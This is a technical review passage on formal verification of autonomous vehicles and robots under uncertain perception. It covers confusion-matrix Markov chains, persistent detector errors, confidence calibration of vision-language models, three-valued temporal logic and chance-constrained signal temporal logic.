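The controller treats each report as true. If the report is "pedestrian", the controller follows a strategy for stopping in cell 56, which the group synthesized assuming perfect perception. If the report is "object", it slows the car to a speed of one. If the report is "nothing", it accelerates towards the maximum speed.

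The algorithm turns all this into a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state:

1. Choose what is truly at the crossing, such as a pedestrian. This selects one column of the matrix.
2. For each position and speed of the car, and for each possible report, find the next position and speed under the controller.
3. Add the probability of that report to the transition between the two states.

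Suppose a car is travelling at speed 3 towards a pedestrian, and would slow to speed 2 if it classified the pedestrian as either "pedestrian" or "object". The transition to speed 2 then has probability 10/15 + 2/15 = 12/15, and the transition to speed 4 has probability 3/15.

A probabilistic model checker, in this case Storm, computes the probability that a run of the chain satisfies the formulas. For formulas of the form G φ, it can do this by finding the probability v(s) of ever reaching a violation from state s. This is 1 if s is itself a violation. For every other state,

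v(s) = Σ P(s, t) × v(t)

where P(s, t) is the probability of moving from s to t and the sum runs over all states t. The smallest solution of these equations gives v, and the probability of satisfying the specification is 1 − v(start).

### The effect of speed

With a pedestrian at the crossing, the probability of stopping correctly generally falls as the car's initial or maximum speed rises. A slow car observes the crossing many more times and can recover from a wrong report. At a maximum speed of one, only the last report matters, so the car stops correctly with probability 10/15, or 67%.

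A car that starts at speed 10 has no room for a mistake. To stop in cell 56 it must slow down at every step, covering 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells. At each of the first nine steps the report must be "pedestrian" or "object", and the tenth must be "pedestrian". The probability is

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.0895

The paper prints this as 0.895, which is a misprint. The car stops correctly in about 9% of runs, not 90%.

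A higher maximum speed has the opposite effect when there is no pedestrian. It makes the car less likely to stop unnecessarily, because a faster car would come to a halt only after several wrong reports. With an object at the crossing and a maximum speed of one, the car avoids an unnecessary stop with probability 13/15, or 87%.

### The trade-off between precision and recall

Lowering a detector's threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Badithela and colleagues built a family of matrices to study this trade-off. If r is recall and p is precision for pedestrians, and all three true classes are equally common, the rates of false pedestrian reports for objects and for empty crossings add up to r(1/p − 1). They split this total evenly between the two. For a car with a maximum speed of one, the matrices give these results:

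| Recall | Precision | Stops for a pedestrian | Drives past an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 95% | 68% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 60% | 98% |

No threshold is best for all three formulas. The first forbids the car to stop, the second requires it to stop, and the same report triggers both the forbidden and the required stops. Changing the threshold therefore improves one result and worsens the other, and only a better detector or a different controller can improve both.

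Combining the results into one number can make a dangerous detector look better. If 1% of crossings have a pedestrian and the rest have an object, the car obeys its rules at 98% of crossings with the detector that has a recall of 0.60, but at only 69% with the detector that has a recall of 0.95. An engineer who maximises the overall probability would choose the first detector, with which the car fails to stop for 40% of pedestrians. The specification therefore needs a separate target for each formula.

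An engineer can also work backwards from such a target to a requirement on the detector. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* does this with Pacti, a tool for dividing a system's requirements among its components. Let d be the distance to the crossing, between 1 and 10 units. The target is that the car handles a pedestrian correctly with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d). By sampling many matrices, the method finds that a detector with recall r of at least 0.6 gives a probability of at least 1.58r − 0.622. Combining the two yields

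r ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d

so the detector needs a recall of about 96% at a distance of 1 and 71% at a distance of 5. This target is far too weak for a real crossing, since at a distance of 5 it allows the car to fail half the time. The linear bound is also loose: even for a perfect detector it guarantees only 95.8%. In a separate analysis, the chapter finds probabilities close to 1 once recall exceeds 99%. It notes that safety-critical applications often demand failure probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion.

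### Independent and persistent errors

The Markov chain draws a new report from the matrix at every step, independently of previous reports. With the example matrix, the detector fails to report a pedestrian at one step in three, so the probability that it fails five times in a row is (1/3)⁵, or 0.004. But if the first error persists because a van is blocking the view, the probability is 1/3, which is 81 times higher.

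Most real cases lie between these extremes. If a miss follows a miss with probability ρ, the probability of five misses in a row is ρ⁴/3:

| Probability that a miss follows a miss | Probability of five misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 1/3 (independent) | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 22% |
| 1 (permanent) | 33% |

All four detectors can have the same confusion matrix. To tell them apart, an engineer has to count how often one miss follows another in labelled sequences of frames. A Markov chain can model this dependence if its state includes the detector's previous report as well as the car's position and speed. With three possible reports, the chain becomes about three times as large, which current model checkers can handle.

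Assuming independence can also make the computed probability of success too low. The car that started at speed 10 needed ten suitable reports in a row, which had a probability of 9% under independence. If the first report instead persists throughout the approach, the car stops correctly whenever that report is "pedestrian", which happens 67% of the time. The independence assumption gives too high a probability when one correct report is enough, as when a car may brake at any of five looks, and too low a probability when every report has to be correct.

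Errors in real recordings do persist across frames. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a detector missed a vehicle ahead in the car's own lane for 38 frames of a nuScenes scene. Even if the detector missed 30% of vehicles, the probability of 38 independent misses in a row would be about 10⁻²⁰. In the same scene, a false detection lasted 24 frames. It required only moderate braking, about 1.5 m/s², but scored higher on the paper's measure of total disruption than two false detections that lasted three frames each and required braking at around 6 m/s².

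Trackers also lose objects after long runs of missed detections. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If the detector misses the vehicle in 20% of frames and the errors are independent, the probability that a given stretch of 14 frames contains only misses is 0.2¹⁴, or about 2 in 10 billion. If the overall miss rate is the same but each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, the probability is about 5%.

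Errors can persist because a condition lasts for a whole drive. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in normal light and 50% in glare, and one drive in ten has glare. In glare, the detector misses a pedestrian five times in a row with probability 0.5⁵, so the overall probability is about 0.3%. Treating errors as independent at the average miss rate of 5.9% gives about 0.7 in a million, which is too low by a factor of more than 4,000. An engineer can avoid this mistake by building one matrix for normal light and another for glare.

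Partly hidden objects cause similar problems. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a person partly blocked the view of a real stop sign as a car approached at 10 miles per hour. The detector's confidence in the sign started high and then dropped, creating an unsafe situation. A matrix split by distance would still average this run with others in which the sign was fully visible.

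### A network for taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues replaced the camera and network with confusion matrices from 11,108 images. They divided distance into five classes and heading into three, and used the model checker PRISM to compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from it.

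The matrix for heading shows high error rates. When the aircraft points straight ahead, TaxiNet classifies its heading as left in 30% of images, and the controller may then turn right. When the aircraft is heading right, TaxiNet classifies its heading as left in 11% of images, which can cause a second right turn and take the heading past the limit.

In the published model, an aircraft that starts on the centre line pointing straight ahead wrongly turns right with probability 0.266, then turns right again with probability 0.037. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 1% for both turns. If whatever caused the first wrong turn also caused the second, that probability would be 27%. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent and come from a distribution that does not change over time, and they leave relaxing this assumption to future work.

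Their second model adds a guard that examines neuron activity inside the network and rejects images on which an error seems likely. The guard accepts 82% of the images, and on those the accuracy for heading rises from 70% to 76%. The probability of a violation falls. After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it gives up only after a set number of rejections in a row. The paper finds that giving up is very unlikely. With the model's limit of ten, the probability is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, if the rejections are independent. They may not be, because a dirty lens or low sun could cause all ten.

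Zeros in the matrices can also understate the error rate. In 2,101 images of an aircraft heading left, TaxiNet never output "right", so the model gives that error a probability of zero. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. The group also computed confidence intervals for the probability of a violation, but left out transitions they had not observed. PRISM analysed 30 steps in under 0.1 seconds, while the interval calculation could not get past four steps in two hours.

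Lighting changes the network's errors considerably. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate TaxiNet confusion matrices for bright and dark conditions. For an aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the bright matrix has 964 correct results and 44 confusions with a neighbouring heading, while the dark matrix has 499 and 621. Since darkness lasts for the whole taxi run, a matrix averaged over both conditions would not describe either accurately.

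The paper analyses each condition with its own matrix and then combines the results. It looks for a number ε such that, if the probability of an error in the next stretch is at most ε under every condition, it remains at most ε under every condition after an error-free stretch under any of them. If such an ε exists and the bound holds at the start, the probability of an error over n stretches is at most nε, regardless of the order in which light and darkness occur. Within each stretch, the method still relies on the matrix for that condition.

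### Intervals instead of single rates

A model checker treats an input detection rate of 0.90 as exact. According to *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the result can be too optimistic because the measured rate comes from a limited number of images and because the true rate changes within each distance band.

They handle the first problem with confidence intervals. With ten distance bands, each interval needs 99.5% confidence for all ten to be correct together with 95% confidence, and the bound after n trials without an error grows from 3/n to about 5.3/n. For the second problem, they fit a smooth curve to the detection rate and widen each interval by the amount the curve changes within the band. The model checker then computes the lowest and highest probability of safety that the intervals allow.

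They tested the method on a simulated car that brakes for a stationary obstacle and must stay more than 5 metres away. In one test, they set the detector's true detection rate to 82% at 20 metres, 50% at 35 metres and 18% at 50 metres. The rate fell from 62% to 38% between 30 and 40 metres, so a single average for that band would be badly wrong at either end. For a car starting 50 metres away at 20 m/s, the range they computed for the probability of safety contained the measured value at every band width they tried. Without the widening, it did so only for very narrow bands.

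Narrower bands contain fewer images each, so they need wider confidence intervals. The guarantee also depends on the fitted curve capturing how much the true rate changes. The intervals don't account for persistent errors, because the model draws each detection independently given the distance.

### How much perception contributes to failures

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tested cars in 54 scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA. With perfect perception, the controllers completed all 54 safely. With a learned perception system, 45 ended unsafely, for example in a collision with the vehicle ahead or a departure from the lane. The paper's method uses a model of the perception errors to correct the perception system's output while the car drives, and it made 33 of the 45 scenarios safe. In the other 12, the errors fell outside the range the model had learned from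 data, so the method's proof of safety did not apply.

These results come from scenarios in which perception often failed. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) combines perception failures with failures of the driving policy, the part of the software that chooses what the car does. It found instead that the policy's failure rate when perception worked correctly had by far the largest effect on safety. This follows largely from the paper's assumption that perception failures are rare, so the policy has correct information about most hazards. The assumption does not hold for a detector that misses a third of pedestrians, as PointPillars did on nuScenes.

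Standard scores such as precision and recall do not show which case applies to a given car. *EPSM* (2025) argues that a perception system can score high on both and still make errors that lead to severe accidents. Its score weights each detection error by the risk it creates and also accounts for lane detection errors. On DeepAccident, a dataset of traffic accidents, this score identified dangerous errors that the standard scores missed.

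## Letting the controller wait when a proposition is uncertain

A detector that must report true or false in every frame does so even when it has almost no evidence. An engineer can instead allow a third value, "uncertain", and have the controller wait for a definite reading. *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Yang, Neary and Topcu, 2024) gave an early demonstration of this approach. The language model GPT-4 drafted the controllers, and Grounded-SAM, an object detector that accepts any text description, evaluated the propositions from camera images.

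### From a task description to a controller that can wait

The user names a task, such as crossing the road at a traffic light. The method then builds the controller as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists the steps of the task: approach the pedestrian crossing, wait for the light to turn green, cross the road.
2. A program turns each step into a state of an automaton. Words such as "if", "wait" and "until" determine the transitions.
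3. GPT-4 gives the precondition and effect of each action. Crossing requires that the robot is at the crossing and the light is green, and it leaves the robot on the other side. These conditions become the propositions that the controller has to read.
4. The program adds a transition from each state back to itself. The controller takes it when a reading is uncertain, and performs no action.
5. The model checker NuSMV checks the controller, combined with a model of its surroundings, against a specification.

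While the robot is running, Grounded-SAM receives the image and the text of each proposition and returns a score between 0 and 1. The proposition counts as true if the score is above 0.45, false if it is below 0.2, and uncertain if it is in between.

Neither GPT-4's three steps nor the specification includes looking for traffic, so the controller can pass the check and still move the agent in front of a car that runs the red light.

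### Crossing a road and clearing blocks

The first test used a sequence of images from a real street. In one of them the light was red, but Grounded-SAM detected a green light with a score of 0.4. Since 0.4 is between the thresholds, the controller waited and crossed only after a later reading was certain. With a single threshold of 0.35, it would have crossed on red.

In the second test, a robot arm had to remove all the red blocks from a table and leave the yellow ones, while a person might add blocks of either colour. The controller targeted a block, classified its colour, moved it off the table if it was red, and started again. It used the same detector and the same two thresholds.

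Each test is a single worked example. The tests show that the mechanism runs on real images, but estimating how often it prevents mistakes would take many more runs.

### How the guarantee works

Let A be the statement "every certain reading is right" and Φ the specification. The model checker proves A → Φ. The proof can succeed because the controller acts only on certain readings, so if they are all right, it never acts on a false proposition. It follows that

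P(Φ) ≥ P(A)

Yang and colleagues estimated the accuracy of the readings on Argoverse, a public collection of driving scenes. Of the readings that counted as true, 98.3% were right, and of those that counted as false, 97.5% were right. Every certain reading is one or the other, so whatever the mix, at least 97.5% of them are right. If a run contains N certain readings and their errors are independent, then

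P(A) ≥ 0.975^N

The crossing example had five certain readings, which gives a bound of 0.975⁵ ≈ 0.88, and one cycle of the arm had three, which gives 0.975³ ≈ 0.93. The bound shrinks quickly in longer runs. At one certain reading per second, it falls to 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08 in less than two minutes.

If the errors may not be independent, the engineer can only add up their probabilities. The chance of at least one error in N readings is at most 0.025N, so the guarantee becomes 1 − 0.025N.

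| Certain readings | Guarantee with independent errors | Guarantee without independence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 92.5% |
| 5 | 88% | 87.5% |
| 20 | 60% | 50% |
| 40 | 36% | 0% |
| 100 | 8% | 0% |

The assumption that errors are independent hardly matters in short runs, but the whole guarantee depends on it from 40 readings on. When errors persist from frame to frame, the product of the per-reading probabilities usually underestimates the chance that every reading is right, as the guarantee requires here.

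*Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by members of the same group, multiplies probabilities under a different condition. Its method filters a robot's video so that it satisfies a rule such as G(person → ¬face). If the frames so far satisfy the rule with probability at least α, and the next frame satisfies it with probability at least β given that they did, then the longer video satisfies it with probability at least αβ. This bound is valid even when frames are dependent, but β must be a lower bound on the probability conditional on the earlier frames. The team calibrates β on separate labelled images, which does not establish that it is. In the team's tests, between 80% and 97% of the videos satisfied the rule, depending on the scenario, and these rates stayed above the computed bounds.

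### Weak points in the accuracy figures

The 97.5% figure comes from driving images, and Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that the validation images and the robot's own images come from the same distribution. The arm's camera sees coloured blocks on a table, so the arm's 93% guarantee uses an accuracy that nobody measured for blocks. By the 3/n rule, only about 120 independent readings for each of the values true and false, all without error, would be needed to support 97.5% with 95% confidence.

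The match is uncertain even for the crossing. The paper gives crosswalks, traffic lights and cars as examples of what Grounded-SAM had to detect in the driving scenes, but detecting a traffic light is a different task from telling whether it is green.

Precision, the fraction of "true" readings that are correct, falls when the proposition is rarely true, and a robot that keeps checking a traffic light while it waits sees mostly red. Suppose the robot crosses when its detector confidently reports "green", which it does for 90% of green lights and 1.5% of red ones. If half the images show green, 98.4% of those reports are correct, but if only one in ten does, 87% are.

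The uncertain range catches only weak detections, so objects that the camera cannot see are a more serious problem. Grounded-SAM returns a score of zero for anything it does not find, which is below 0.2, so the controller treats the object as certainly absent. If the controller may cross when "a car is approaching" is false, the robot will enter the road without waiting when a car is hidden behind a van.

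### The printed specifications

The paper prints the specification for the crossing as ¬(cross ∧ ¬green). Without an "always", LTL evaluates this only at the first step, when the robot is still approaching the crossing. The intended formula is

G ¬(cross ∧ ¬green)

For the arm, the paper prints ¬place ∧ yellow, where "place" means moving the targeted block off the table. This formula needs brackets as well as an "always". As printed, "not" applies only to "place", so the formula requires that at the first step the arm is not placing a block and the block is yellow. Adding G alone would make things worse, since G(¬place ∧ yellow) forbids the arm to remove any block and requires the targeted block to be yellow at every step. The intended rule, that the arm never removes a yellow block, is

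G ¬(place ∧ yellow)

The printed version would fail from any starting state without a yellow block. Yang and colleagues report that the controller passed, so they presumably checked the intended rule, but an engineer who copies the formula from the paper would check the printed version instead.

### Can a model's confidence be trusted?

A score is calibrated if it matches the rate of correct answers, so that readings with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Grounded-SAM's raw scores are not calibrated, so the two thresholds needed validation data. Later systems often use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. They ask it a yes-or-no question about each proposition and use the probability it assigns to its answer as the score.

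Sharan, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification*, set the threshold for such scores with 40,000 pairs of images and captions. They made the mismatched pairs by giving an image the caption of another image chosen at random. Most of these pairs are easy to reject, since a caption about a baseball game rarely fits a photograph of a kitchen. A robot has to reject "the light is green" for an image that differs from a correct one only in the colour of a lamp, so its threshold would need to be tested on pairs like that.

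Researchers usually summarise calibration as the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Zero is perfect. Several results from 2026 show how much this error depends on the way the model is used:

- Reasoning step by step before answering often makes the answer's probability less reliable. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that the error of one model on mathematical questions about images rose from 0.047 to 0.200. Asking the model several times and measuring how often its answers agree worked better. With reasoning, this was the best-calibrated measure in 13 of 16 settings. It also takes several queries per reading, which slows the controller down.
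- The average can hide a bias towards "yes". In *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026), the model Qwen3-VL-8B answered 13,077 yes-or-no questions about whether two people with different maps understood each other. When it saw both maps, its error was 0.094 where the right answer was "yes" and 0.403 where it was "no". Without images, the two figures were 0.263 and 0.235. The task is far from robotics, but the same bias on "the crossing is clear" would produce the dangerous kind of mistake.
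- Training a model to state calibrated confidence may not connect that confidence to what it sees. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied the model's written analysis of an image and measured how far its stated confidence in that analysis moved. The confidence stayed nearly the same in about 64% to 73% of cases before calibration training, and in 70% to 79% after it.

Confidence was also a poor guide to reliability in a robotics test. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) correlated the confidence of three models with the reliability of their predictions. In one setting, when confidence was measured as the probability of the chosen answer, the correlations were 0.190, 0.086 and 0.015. Even the highest accounts for less than 4% of the variation in reliability. A robot that waited whenever such a score fell below a threshold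 would wait at nearly arbitrary moments.

### Accuracy on the propositions robots need

The accuracy of the readings limits the guarantee, however well the thresholds are chosen. In *SkillWrapper* (2025), a vision-language model classified propositions correctly 86.7% of the time for a Franka arm, whose task had 11 propositions, and 98.5% of the time for a two-armed Kuka robot, whose task had 13. If the errors are independent, the model gets every proposition in a given image right about 21% of the time for the Franka and 82% for the Kuka. According to the paper, a single wrong value can make planning fail.

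*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using such models. In the first, the model answers yes-or-no questions about propositions, and a conventional planner chooses the actions. In the second, the model chooses the actions itself. Averaged over five open models, the first method solved more of the tasks that involved rearranging coloured blocks (46% against 9%) but fewer of the simulated household tasks (5% against 34%).

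The difference follows the accuracy of the readings. Strong models were almost perfect at telling whether one block was to the left of another. The household propositions were harder, as the results of GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model in the comparison, show for the longest tasks:

| Proposition | Readings that were right |
|---|---|
| the robot is holding the object | 98% |
| the object is on top of another | 94% |
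| the object is inside another | 88% |
| the object is next to another | 73% |
| the object is within reach | 63% |
| the container is open | 53% |

A household task could need up to 120 readings. At 97.5% accuracy with independent errors, the chance that all 120 are right is about 5%, and at 99% it is about 30%. For a 90% chance, each reading would have to be right 99.9% of the time. Merler and colleagues also found that when the model wrongly rejected a precondition, the planner could reach a dead end, and when it wrongly accepted one, the robot kept attempting an impossible action.

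### Formulas with an unknown value

A controller that stops whenever any proposition is uncertain often stops unnecessarily. If each of ten propositions is uncertain in 5% of frames, independently of the others, the controller stops in about 40% of frames, even though some of the uncertain propositions may not matter at that moment.

Three-valued logic can identify many of these cases. *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis* (2026) uses Kleene's strong logic, which orders the values as false < unknown < true. "And" takes the lower of two values and "or" takes the higher. "Not" swaps true and false and leaves unknown unchanged. The condition at_crossing ∧ green is therefore false when the robot is not at the crossing, even if the colour of the light is unknown.

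The same rules show why waiting is the right response to an unknown light. The formula red → ¬enter is equivalent to ¬red ∨ ¬enter. If the car waits, ¬enter is true, so the formula is true even though "red" is unknown. If the car enters, the formula is unknown. An engineer can extend the rules to whole traces by taking the lowest value over all steps for G and the highest for F.

Kleene's logic sometimes labels a formula "unknown" even though its truth value is certain, because it evaluates each part of the formula separately. If "red" is unknown, red ∨ ¬red is also unknown, although one of the two must be true.

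Other systems use different rules, which can remove the protection. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), the vision-language model can output "unknown", but the software treats the proposition as false. This is cautious for "the light is green", but for "a pedestrian is at the crossing" it makes the controller treat the crossing as clear. An engineer who adopts this rule has to word every proposition so that "false" is the safe answer.

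*FVScore* (2026), a method for evaluating videos, keeps the confidence scores and computes "always" as their average. A video with 99 frames scoring 1 and one frame scoring 0 therefore gets 0.99, whereas taking the lowest score would give 0. Averaging may suit a judgement of video quality, but in a safety rule the one bad frame could be the collision.

### What waiting costs

If low sun keeps the score for "green" at 0.4, the crossing robot waits at the kerb through every green phase without violating its specification. Yang and colleagues checked only safety rules, so their results do not cover this failure.

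Adding the requirement F other_side would reveal it. The model checker would return a run in which every reading is uncertain and the controller takes the self-transition for ever. The engineer could exclude such runs by assuming G F ¬uncertain, which says that certain readings keep coming, but a dirty lens breaks that assumption. A time limit is more practical:

G(uncertain → F[0, 5 s] (¬uncertain ∨ fallback))

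Here "fallback" means that the robot has started another safe procedure, such as calling an operator.

In moving traffic, "no action" is ambiguous. If it means keeping the current speed, a car at 15 m/s travels 15 metres during ten uncertain frames. If it means braking, the car may stop on a motorway with a lorry behind it, or halfway across a junction. Similarly, if "the cup is empty" becomes uncertain while a robot arm is pouring, staying in the current state means that the arm keeps pouring.

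The self-transition is safe for the crossing robot because the robot is standing on the pavement when it reads the light. An engineer therefore has to examine each state and give the controller a different response where standing still is dangerous. This is easy for some tasks. For example, the privacy filter of Choi and colleagues can blur more of the image when a proposition is uncertain and let the robot carry on.

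### Looking again and asking others

Waiting helps only if the next image is better. In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore have the robot turn the camera, switch to another one, or take a new image after a short delay. They use conformal prediction, calibrated on about 3,000 objects in 542 simulated images, to convert the vision model's confidence into a lower bound on the probability that it identified the object correctly. If the bound is below 0.7, the robot looks again.

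On 50 real driving scenes, looking again raised the average bound from 0.842 to 0.936. Part of the rise is automatic, because the method rejects images that score below 0.7. That threshold is also low for a run with several readings, since five independent readings that barely pass it would give a guarantee of only 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

Even when the robot could look again for a better image, the original language model's plans satisfied the specifications with an average probability of only 32%. After the team fine-tuned the model on plans that had passed a model checker, the average was 96%. Four of the 50 plans still broke a rule, but the car would not have carried them out because the model's confidence in each was below a second threshold. That left at most 46 plans, and by the 3/n rule, finding no violations in 46 plans is compatible with a true violation rate as high as about 6%.

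These specifications have the "always" that the earlier paper left out. One of them also makes needless waiting a violation:

G((green_light ∧ ¬pedestrian) → X ¬wait)

A controller that stands still at a green light because its reading is uncertain breaks this rule, so the wait appears in the results as a violation.

A car can also ask another vehicle with a better view. In *UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, 2025), cars exchange short text messages that include calibrated confidence scores. In one example, a car merging onto a motorway learns from a second car about a third vehicle near the merge. To limit messaging, each car contacts only nearby vehicles heading towards the place it wants to reach. In simulation, the method improved a driving safety score by 31% and reduced communication by 63%. The method needs other equipped cars in the right place, and fog can obscure all of their cameras'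 views at once.

Looking again from the same spot cannot reveal an object inside a closed cabinet. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, describe a household robot that has to bring a bowl from a cabinet to the sink. A system that can only treat propositions as true or false keeps planning to drive to the bowl, which it cannot see, and never finishes the task.

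The vision-language model can answer "null" when the image does not contain enough evidence. It has this option because training images usually show whatever the question is about, so the model's probabilities for "true" and "false" are unreliable when the object is missing. A "null" sets the probability to 0.5 and leaves the robot's earlier estimate unchanged. For other answers, the software keeps the probability instead of rounding it to true or false, and the planner looks for actions that work in all of the most likely situations. In the bowl example, the robot opens the cabinet first.

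Azran and colleagues tested this on a harder version of the *ViPlan* household tasks that omits the original benchmark's information about hidden objects. Both methods used GPT-4.1 to evaluate the propositions.

| Tasks | Solved with true or false only | Solved with "null" and probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| short | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| medium | 21.4% | 57.1% |
| long | 0.0% | 66.7% |

All the percentages for the long tasks are multiples of one ninth, which suggests a small sample. The comparison also changes both the third answer and the planner, so it does not separate their effects.

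## Planning with probabilities instead of true and false

The household robot that opened a cabinet to look for a bowl kept a probability for each proposition instead of rounding it to true or false. A planner can use such probabilities to require a minimum probability inside the formula, plan where to look next, replan when a label proves wrong, or prepare for every label that is plausible given the sensor data. Each approach requires different knowledge about the sensor.

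### A probability bound inside the formula

Jha, Raman and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic*, add probabilities to the predicates of signal temporal logic (STL) and leave its temporal operators unchanged. Their reasoning is that perception is uncertain about the state of the world at one instant, whereas the order and deadlines of a mission are usually certain. A basic statement has the form

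Pr(a·x + b ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where x is the vehicle's state and δ is the permitted probability of error. The coefficients a and b describe a line in the world, such as the edge of an obstacle, and perception supplies them as Gaussian estimates.

Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle, and perception estimates the distance with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The requirement Pr(distance ≥ 2) ≥ 1 − δ is then equivalent to

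μ − zσ ≥ 2

where z is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability δ. For δ = 0.01, z is 2.33. If σ is 0.3 metres, the estimated distance must be at least 2.70 metres, and if fog doubles σ, it must be at least 3.40 metres. The new constraint contains only the mean and the standard deviation, so a standard optimiser can handle it.

Jha and colleagues write the general constraint as μ·x + b − ErfInv(ε)‖Σ^½x‖ ≤ 0, where ε is the risk assigned to this constraint and Σ is the covariance. ErfInv must mean the Gaussian quantile here, which is negative for small ε, so the term adds a margin. Many software libraries have a similarly named function that returns a small positive number instead, and using it would make the constraint slightly looser than one that ignores uncertainty.

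A vehicle usually has to satisfy many such constraints at once. The method divides the permitted risk among them, because the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. With 20 constraints and a total risk of 1%, each gets 0.05%, and z rises to 3.29. The resulting margins are often wider than necessary. In one test with a limit of 1%, Jha and colleagues found violations in 8 of 10,000 simulations, or 0.08%. In another, they moved risk from constraints that did not affect the path to those that did. This shortened the path by 6% and took 119 seconds of computing.

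Greater uncertainty can also change the manoeuvre. In a simulation, a car had to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle, and the plan was to speed up and pass it before the oncoming traffic arrived. When the group made the standard deviation of the traffic's estimated speed ten times larger, the car slowed down and let the traffic go first.

The formula G(Pr(safe) ≥ 0.99) limits the risk at each step, not over the whole run. Over 100 steps, the permitted risks add up to 100%. To guarantee a total risk of at most 1%, an engineer can allow only 0.01% per step, which raises z to 3.72.

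It also matters where the probability appears in an implication. G(Pr(pedestrian) ≥ 0.95 → ¬enter) allows a car to enter a crossing when the probability that a pedestrian is on it is 0.9. The safe version, G(enter → Pr(¬pedestrian) ≥ 0.99), requires the car to be at least 99% certain that the crossing is clear. Jha and colleagues use separate negation symbols to distinguish being less than 95% certain that someone is there from being 95% certain that nobody is.

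Sadigh and Kapoor (2016), in *Safe Control under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, developed a similar logic at about the same time. It uses twice as many auxiliary variables as the encoding of Jha and colleagues, but it accepts any probability limit, whereas theirs needs δ below 0.5.

### How bad a violation is

A chance constraint counts a near miss and a crash as equal violations. Risk-based STL, which *Control Barrier Functions for Nonholonomic Systems under Risk Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) compares with chance constraints, can also account for the size of a violation. Let the shortfall be 2 metres minus the true distance. The value at risk at the 99% level is the shortfall that only 1% of cases exceed. Requiring it to be at most zero amounts to the chance constraint above. The conditional value at risk is the average shortfall in the worst 1% of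 cases.

For Gaussian errors with σ = 0.3 metres, the two measures require similar margins, 0.70 and 0.80 metres. They differ much more if the sensor occasionally makes large errors. Suppose that once in 200 frames the software also confuses the obstacle with another object and reports it 5 metres too far away. The value at risk then requires a margin of about 0.77 metres, because it allows failures of any size in 1% of cases. The conditional value at risk requires about 2.9 metres. Even that margin would not prevent a collision when the 5-metre error occurs, because the measure averages this error with milder ones. For both calculations, the engineer also needs to know how often the large error happens, which cannot be learned from a Gaussian curve fitted to ordinary readings.

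Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, weigh violations of whole traffic rules. Their uncertainty concerns what other road users will do, not the sensor's labels. They argue that the probability of satisfying a formula ignores both how serious a violation is and when it happens. They therefore give each type of violation a cost c and compute the expected value of

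Σ γᵗ c(zₜ)

where zₜ is the state at step t and the discount factor γ, which is less than 1, reduces the weight of later events. An engineer has to choose γ carefully. A car at 15 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² needs almost four seconds to stop. With ten steps a second and γ = 0.9, a collision four seconds ahead has only 1.5% of the weight of an immediate one, although the car has to brake now to avoid it.

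### Moving to get a better measurement

Robots can often reduce their uncertainty by going somewhere with a better view. Belief-space planning accounts for this by predicting how each movement would change the robot's belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world given the measurements so far.

A common test is the light-dark domain, in which a robot measures its own position accurately in bright areas and poorly in dark ones. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) represents the light by a function m, the information that one measurement adds at a given position. For a single coordinate, a measurement reduces the variance from σ² to σ′², where

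1/σ′² = 1/σ² + m

and m is 1 divided by the variance of the measurement noise.

Suppose the robot starts with σ = 1 metre and has to stop within 0.5 metres of a target with probability 95%. It must first reduce σ to at most 0.255 metres. In the dark, where the noise has a standard deviation of 2 metres, m is 0.25 and the robot needs 58 independent measurements. In the light, where the standard deviation is 0.2 metres, m is 25 and one measurement is enough. A detour to the light is therefore worthwhile if it takes less time than the measurements in the dark, as long as errors in the robot's movement don't add too much uncertainty on the way back.

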